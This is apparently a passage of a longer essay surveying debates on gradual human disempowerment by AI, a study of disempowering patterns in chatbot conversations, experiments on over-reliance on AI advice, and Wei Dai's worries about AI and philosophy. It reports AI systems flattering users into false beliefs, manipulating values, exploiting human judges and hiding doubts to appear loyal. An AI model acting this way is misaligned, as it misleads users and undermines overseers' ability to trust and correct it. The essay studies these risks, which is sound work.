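Accurate AI would make false beliefs less common, which would remove some of the worst cultural variants. But much of culture is neither true nor false. In the example, one account of the good life could crowd out the other without either containing a factual error. A selection of true statements can also mislead, even without a hostile state behind it. If every publisher asks an accurate AI for the true story that will hold each reader's attention longest, every publisher gets what it asked for, but readers end up with a picture of the world that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that systems can drift even while each AI successfully follows its instructions.

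Culture also shapes what people want, which is a problem for the paper's definition of alignment. A culture could score well on "gives people what they want" by changing their wants. The paper acknowledges this but replies that researchers can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That works for hunger or early death, but it is harder for a change in values, because people before and after the change would disagree about whether it was a loss.

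*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims the harm is already visible in recommendation algorithms that radicalise politics and shift elections, but the source it cites is from 2014, which is too early to establish effects on that scale.

Regulating culture to protect human influence is risky, because a state with the power to control how culture evolves would also control how citizens understand the state. Critics of epistemic security raise a similar objection. Kulveit and colleagues prefer to start by measuring things such as the share of widely consumed content made by people, and with rules that keep AI output understandable to humans. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, since anyone who ignores them gains an advantage.

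### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the gradual disempowerment argument in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution. He thought it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced", and asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected AI to be decentralised, with many human owners, because people were already cloning capable models cheaply. He argued that a lone individual has always been nearly powerless against a society united against them, but that societies rarely unite in that way. He saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans, and thought American and Chinese systems especially unlikely to.

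Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that the paper doesn't rely on collusion. He is clearly right, because the whole argument rests on competition. A company that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't, and more rivals increase the pressure not to wait. Mowshowitz also points out that checks and balances among AIs would do little for people, just as those among humans do little for monkeys.

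Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz answers that nobody was in charge, but human preferences still shaped events, and systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down. But Cowen mentions the economist Robin Hanson's worry that even now, no reliable competitive process keeps cultural evolution on course. If Hanson is right, the old safeguard was already failing, and AI would remove less protection than the paper suggests, though culture would still be poorly protected.

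*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that culture has had to keep humans alive and productive, and that this constraint would disappear once their labour was obsolete, but doubts that people would therefore lose influence over culture. It argues that even without wages, people would own capital, so they would still have the money and decide which culture to pay for. Those who fell for exploitative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who chose better and did well.

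This is a good objection to the idea that AI producers would simply take over, but it depends on people recognising success in time and on their idea of success staying sound while the culture around them changes. The wealth might also belong to very few people. The notes accept this and consider extreme concentration of power much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. They guess that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either concentrated power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They reasonably ask how a few dozen leaders with truthful superintelligent advisers would fail to notice their own decline.

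The notes also give a stronger version of the argument, in which people stop wanting such advisers. Firms gain from using AI that pursues some worthless goals of its own, and people adopt ideologies that excuse this. Most people then choose AI that is reliable where it can be checked but plays down humanity's long-term losses. They take warnings from the minority with truthful AI as attacks on their status. In this world, an assistant could pass every factual test and still contribute to humanity's loss of influence.

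The notes suggest that, because the process is gradual, people could wait until they understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Finnveden's point that early choices may be hard to reverse counts against waiting, but waiting has some appeal while nobody can say which choices those are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give societies more time to adapt.

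### Would an AI of one's own help?

Other critics think that giving everyone an AI that faithfully represented them would mostly solve the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers this one of the best approaches. An AI loyal to its user would warn them about a loss of influence and work to prevent it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post goes further and compares an AI that acts as an extension of its user to prosthetic legs, and reliance on an independent agent to being carried in a sedan chair.

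The paper itself recommends such delegates, but Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would help only at the margin. If individuals get AI representatives, companies and states will get them too, and can pay for stronger ones. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever person suing a large company can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal model would probably lose to the most powerful model the company can afford. A company's AI systems can also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal ones serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He adds that most purely economic solutions ignore where human preferences come from, so a loyal AI might faithfully pursue wishes instilled by a drifting culture.

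David Duvenaud, another co-author of the original paper, is less certain. He asks whether problems of collective action get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states, or they might commit themselves to threats in such elaborate ways that no settlement is possible. He also imagines monkeys whose forest borders a rich city. Some have honest human advocates, and some own index funds. But governments and companies bid for the land or tax it so heavily that the monkeys eventually have to sell, and rent then bankrupts them.

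Experiments could test part of this disagreement. Kulveit's research group tried having AI systems negotiate with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. For now, it rests mostly on intuitions about how well very capable agents would cooperate.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

Data on individual users is easier to get. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

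A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that, in a given situation, their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince the resident that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when that isn't their real view, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

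By this definition, deference, such as a child's to a parent or a patient's to a doctor, is disempowering only if it distorts the beliefs, values or actions of the person deferring. Losing a skill is disempowering if the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately, judging what matters or acting on it. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because they still know where they are and can go where they want.

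The GPS example is persuasive as long as the GPS works. The definition is based on outcomes, so it leaves out how helpless people would be if an AI they all relied on failed. A low rate of situational disempowerment would therefore not resolve concerns about epistemic autonomy or gradual disempowerment.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three kinds:

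| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

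These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had cut off relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of value judgement distortion, but their method could only detect harm that users noticed and told the chatbot about.

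Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. Changes in the models or in who leaves ratings may have contributed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

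Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or judgement. This counts against the hope that consumer demand will keep culture healthy, because people seem to give an AI lower ratings only for harm they notice, and higher ratings for flattering errors they miss. Companies that train on such ratings may select for these errors. In a test of one model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, optimising for its scores made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

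The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it can't follow a person over months. The AI raters were also imperfect. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The study also doesn't measure influence over culture as a whole. It proposes that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the AI distorts what those teams value, more of the economy and culture will reflect the distortion.

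Greater accuracy would help with many of these problems. The AI rarely invented facts outright. Reality distortion came mostly from agreeing too readily with users, and next most often from giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer. The most common subject was what another person was thinking, so an accurate AI would often have to say it didn't know.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

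Users may also become less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI. The researchers chose the questions and a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the advice would nearly always be wrong.

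In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for those with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Some participants must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

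In the next three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded them of these stakes before every question, those with AI asked for its advice less often and declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. Those without AI declined 41% of the time. These results imply that participants lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the pattern was similar.

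The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't. The payments made people somewhat more cautious with or without AI, which suggests that they could still use their judgement when they had a reason to. Larger stakes might have helped more.

These experiments are good evidence of over-reliance because the AI's advice was wrong, so following it can't be described as sensible delegation. They show less about how people use accurate AI. Under those payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so people with an AI that was right 99% of the time would be making the best choice if they never said "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether willingness to decline falls as far when the AI is usually right.

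Deciding when to rely on an AI is harder when it is right about most things. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these stronger models often answered correctly, but all three were wrong about what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A participant using one of them should have taken most of its advice but declined to answer that question. They would have needed some sign that this answer was less reliable than the others.

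## Wei Dai on whether humans and AI can get philosophical questions right

Wei Dai is concerned with questions that observation can't settle, such as which beings matter morally, and he doubts that people or AI systems are ready to answer them. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, and he has written about AI safety for years. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes how he came to these questions. An interest in science at about age ten led him to ask how science works, and then to probability theory and decision theory, which studies how to choose well. By about 35 he was asking what philosophers are doing when they work on any of these subjects.

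In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no established method. By this definition, a question can stop being philosophical once people have a method for answering it. People once had to argue about nature from first principles, but they can now run experiments because philosophers helped work out how to do science. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method, and metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Dai would like someone to work out how to do philosophy, as philosophers helped to do for science, so that people understand it at least as well as they now understand mathematics.

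Unlike a mathematical debate, which a proof can end, a philosophical debate may always have another counterargument. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can rewrite its output any number of times. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops rewriting and its last answer is right, but someone watching it never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

### The argument

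Dai makes his case across many posts and comments. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will force people to act on philosophical questions, and acting on wrong answers could cause waste on an astronomical scale.
2. People are slow and unreliable at answering these questions, and both unfamiliar conditions and skilful arguments easily lead them astray.
3. AI improves fastest where somebody can check its answers quickly and cheaply.
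4. AI may therefore transform the world before people can answer the questions themselves or judge the answers that AI gives.

The conclusion depends on the questions being urgent. Philosophers have argued about some of them for thousands of years without disaster, but Dai expects faster technological progress to create many new questions about how to use the technology safely.

### How people go wrong

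In a passage quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, Dai suggested thinking of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture". An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and fail on a strange or deliberately altered one. Dai expects human values to have similar weaknesses, because people have tested them in only a narrow range of situations. In December 2018 he described two "neglected problems" that follow from this.

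One concern is that a helpful AI might corrupt people's values by accident. It could give them power faster than their morals can adapt, or entertainment they can't resist. While trying to work out what someone most wants, it might search through so many possibilities that it finds one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. It could also sincerely offer a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

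The other is deliberate manipulation, where Dai thinks attackers have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure whether a target has accepted the new values, so an AI can learn what works. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good test for that. People could refuse to listen to anyone, but then they would stop learning about morality too.

People can compare their values with what they would endorse after careful reflection, which answers the objection that values can't be mistaken because there is nothing to compare them with. This comparison explains what went wrong for someone who joins a cult and later regrets it, but it is less useful when the person never regrets it.

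Another objection is that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that people may eventually reason their way to correct judgements if they have enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it. But Nazism and cults suggest that human persuaders can already overcome such reasoning. In the most impressive successes of explicit reasoning, such as modern physics, people could also use experiments to correct their mistakes.

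### What hands have to do with it

In January 2024, AI image generators could produce a convincing face but often gave people six fingers or two thumbs. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) uses this to show how one ability can lag far behind others in the same system. Hands can take many poses, objects often hide parts of them, and they fill only a small part of most pictures, so the systems learned little about them from the training data.

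Dai nevertheless considered hands a fairly easy problem in the long run, because people understand how hands work, can photograph as many as they need, and can immediately spot a bad picture. Philosophy is also short of good training data, but nobody can quickly produce more, explain exactly what makes it good, or easily tell whether an AI is improving.

The comparison explains why philosophy might lag but can't show that it will, because general reasoning ability might make up for poor data. Dai has also acknowledged that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

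The mathematics of 2026 is a useful contrast. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. Nobody had to read it because it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

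These proofs show that AI can find long and original lines of reasoning, which philosophy also needs. But AI learned to do this in a subject where a computer can check the result, so the proofs don't test Dai's claim about philosophy. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, expects that extra computing power will probably help most on tasks where incremental progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics. He also expects the gains to spread as AI gets better at detecting small differences in quality. If that happens in philosophy, the gap could close, but someone would still need to know that the AI was detecting the right differences.

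### Which digital minds matter?

Suppose a company wants to run ten million copies of an AI system for a year and then delete them. It asks an AI adviser whether the copies matter morally.

Suppose there are only two serious theories of consciousness. In one, anything that processes information in the right pattern has experiences, and in the other, only living tissue can. They give the same verdict on every person and animal but different verdicts on software. An adviser that has learned to match the accepted verdicts on 1,000 people and animals will score 100% whichever theory it has learned, so the company can't learn anything about the copies from its score.

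Asking the copies wouldn't settle it either, because they learned from human writing and might talk about pain whether or not they feel any. Researchers could trace the computations that produce this talk, but they would need to know which theory was true to interpret what they found. Even then, the company would have to decide whether consciousness is enough to matter morally, and whether ten million identical copies count ten million times or once.

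The adviser could set out all the arguments and leave the decision to people. Dai points out that arguments, counterarguments and replies form a tree that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people must explore before they can trust a conclusion. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 arguments, which would take a full-time reader about two and a half years at five minutes each. Even philosophers who have read the same arguments often disagree about what follows. Many people would be tempted to let the AI decide.

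The company would presumably like to hear that the copies don't matter, and campaigners for digital minds would like to hear the opposite. Both could pay for AI that produces persuasive arguments for their side.

### Progress that is only apparent

Dai worries that AI might seem to get better at philosophy without improving, or while improving less than it seems to. In a comment on his post about hands, he wrote that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy because it was so obviously bad at it. If it improved superficially, many more people might trust it, and they could be hard to dissuade.

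That protection is already weakening. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone argued that Claude already reasons better about philosophy than many of the people in power, so it would be best to hand the thinking to AI. Dai replied that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, and asked whether anybody knew what the chatbot Grok was telling its owner, Elon Musk.

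Dai also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. An AI that is better at producing plausible arguments than correct ones could fill the field with appealing but mistaken arguments, or convince people that their own bad ideas are good. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden have a similar concern about epistemically misaligned tools.

### Would a competent AI defer to people?

Making an AI competent at philosophy could create another problem, because the AI couldn't be certain that it was right to defer to people. Philosophers disagree about what values are and whether any are objectively correct, so Dai argues that a competent AI should be uncertain about this too. It would then have to take seriously moral realism, the view that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist and conflict with what humans want, perhaps the AI should follow the facts.

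Training an AI to be completely loyal might then distort its philosophy. It might become convinced that there are no moral facts, because this belief fits most easily with loyalty. It might accept uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values, or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Dai published this argument soon after thinking of it, and was unsure how much it should change his views.

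One reply is to give different tasks to different AI systems. One could research philosophy without acting, another could use the results to plan on people's behalf, and others could just follow instructions. This seems promising because a system that only writes papers has less need for a view about whom to obey, but people would still have to judge the papers.

### Can AI help solve the problem?

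Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, offers a more hopeful view in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Because some of these cases may have no objectively correct answer, he wants AI to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of this by default, but thinks it will be harder to make AI disposed to do this kind of philosophy.

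Carlsmith denies that people have to answer all the big questions now, or even know how they will eventually be answered. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and most are not catastrophic. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to know that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He would first build AI that avoids such behaviour, and then use it to help with the subtler problems. He makes an exception for manipulation, because people will be exposed to it as soon as they work with very capable AI. The AI therefore needs to understand well from the start what counts as manipulation.

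Carlsmith suggests training AI on excellent examples of human philosophy, having the best human judges evaluate its work, and using scalable oversight for work beyond the judges' ability. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their values in a contained setting and see what happens.

Dai responded that these methods might not be good enough. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and a very capable AI could learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses. If AI had overtaken people at most things but still lagged in philosophy, it might be too late to stop. He later noted a narrow exception, in which the AI systems themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to pause.

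*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* also explains why learning to judge arguments might not be enough. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one proposes and evaluates based on what one has learned. Researchers might train an AI to imitate human evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. The other two parts are harder to imitate, because there are few examples of people coming up with important new ideas and the changes in how people think are mostly invisible. Leaving these parts out might do little harm at first but a lot in the long run.

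Carlsmith and Dai agree most about manipulation, and both recognise that ethics lacks the empirical feedback that forecasting has. They disagree mainly about timing. Carlsmith's plan works if trustworthy AI help arrives before people make irreversible choices, and neither can show whether it will.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that AI would probably get closer than humans even if it didn't find them. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, but they acquired some anyway through general intelligence, and AI might do the same.

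The essay also describes two plans. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, and the best of these systems grade the next generation. This plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But if each generation has a 95% chance of choosing successors that are better and not merely more convincing, the chance of getting through 20 generations without a mistake is only about 36%. Later generations might correct earlier mistakes or inherit them. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

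In the second plan, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weights to intuition and simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. In the company's case, the tests could show whether preferring simpler theories usually leads to the truth, which might help in choosing between the two theories of consciousness. But as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, good reasoning in checkable subjects may differ from good reasoning elsewhere, and moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

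Agreement between different systems would be only partly reassuring, because they might share the same mistakes. When a commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested comparing many models of philosophical reasoning, Dai replied that they could all fail on a class of problems nobody had yet thought to test.

### Is there a correct method to find?

Some critics think metaphilosophy is too broad to work on. One commented on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that any problem leads to metaphilosophy if one thinks about it hard enough. The critic argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and so expected to learn more philosophy from running the company they were building. Dai asked which philosophical questions running a company would clarify. The critic mentioned practical decision-making and a better understanding of their own values.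 That is a fair answer, but it doesn't help much with questions about digital minds.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats philosophical reasoning more narrowly, as the ability to find valid ways of dividing the world into parts that people can study separately, as physics and economics do. It proposes formalising that ability, which would give researchers something more definite to work on, though it is less clear how this would help them work out what matters morally.

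The same critic suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy. Dai considers this a real possibility and wishes more people would study it. Another commenter argued that the problem would remain even then, because if there is no correct method for AI to discover, people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand the work over.

A reader of the post about hands pointed out that philosophers from rival traditions often don't recognise each other's work as philosophy at all, and that ChatGPT's default style annoyed friends from a different tradition. Dai hopes that better understanding what each tradition is doing will show how to proceed. If that understanding comes too late, he expects AI developers to choose training data according to their own taste in philosophy and everyone else to hope that this turns out well.

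In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Dai has argued elsewhere that institutions can't just adopt the view with the best arguments, because people disagree about which arguments are best. He thinks settling that disagreement may take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it. Such a breakthrough would be very hard to achieve, and people with different religions live together without that kind of agreement. But political compromise would protect digital minds less well, because they would have no vote until somebody decided that they mattered.

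### Why Dai wants a pause

Dai thinks the difficulty of philosophy is another reason to pause or stop AI development, and is puzzled that philosophers who worry about AI don't make the same argument. One objection is that a pause would be perhaps ten times more useful later, when AI could help with the problem. Dai replies that by then AI would probably speed up coding, science and manipulation much more than philosophy. He also sees no reason to assume there can be only one pause. An early one could set a precedent and give researchers time to make later AI better at philosophy.

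This is a good reply if governments can pause more than once. Dai agrees that if they would tolerate only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it. Critics also worry that a problem nobody knows how to solve could justify a very costly pause with no obvious end.

If there is no pause, Dai would ask AI for advice on high-level strategy, starting with which questions he should ask it. But strategic advice is also hard to check, and he recognises that somebody would have to persuade politicians and the public to trust it.

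### What an accurate answer would be

A forecast is accurate if the event happens, but an "accurate" answer to a moral question could mean at least two things. If moral realism is true, it is an answer that matches a moral fact. Otherwise, it might be the answer that people would reach after careful reflection, which is close to what Carlsmith wants. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the second kind would be easier for AI to find, because one could in principle test what people would conclude under given conditions. But choosing those conditions, including how long people should reflect and which arguments they should hear, is another philosophical question.

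The two meanings could conflict in the case of the company with ten million copies. Suppose the copies suffer, but people would conclude after long reflection that software can't. An adviser that reported this conclusion would be right about what people would conclude but terribly wrong about whether the copies suffer. An adviser that said the copies suffer would be right, but people would have no independent way to confirm it and might reject its advice.

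Dai recommends that people this uncertain keep their options open and avoid possible moral catastrophes until they have better answers. For example, the company could store the copies instead of deleting them. That would be cheap and easy to reverse, but it wouldn't help if the copies suffer while running.
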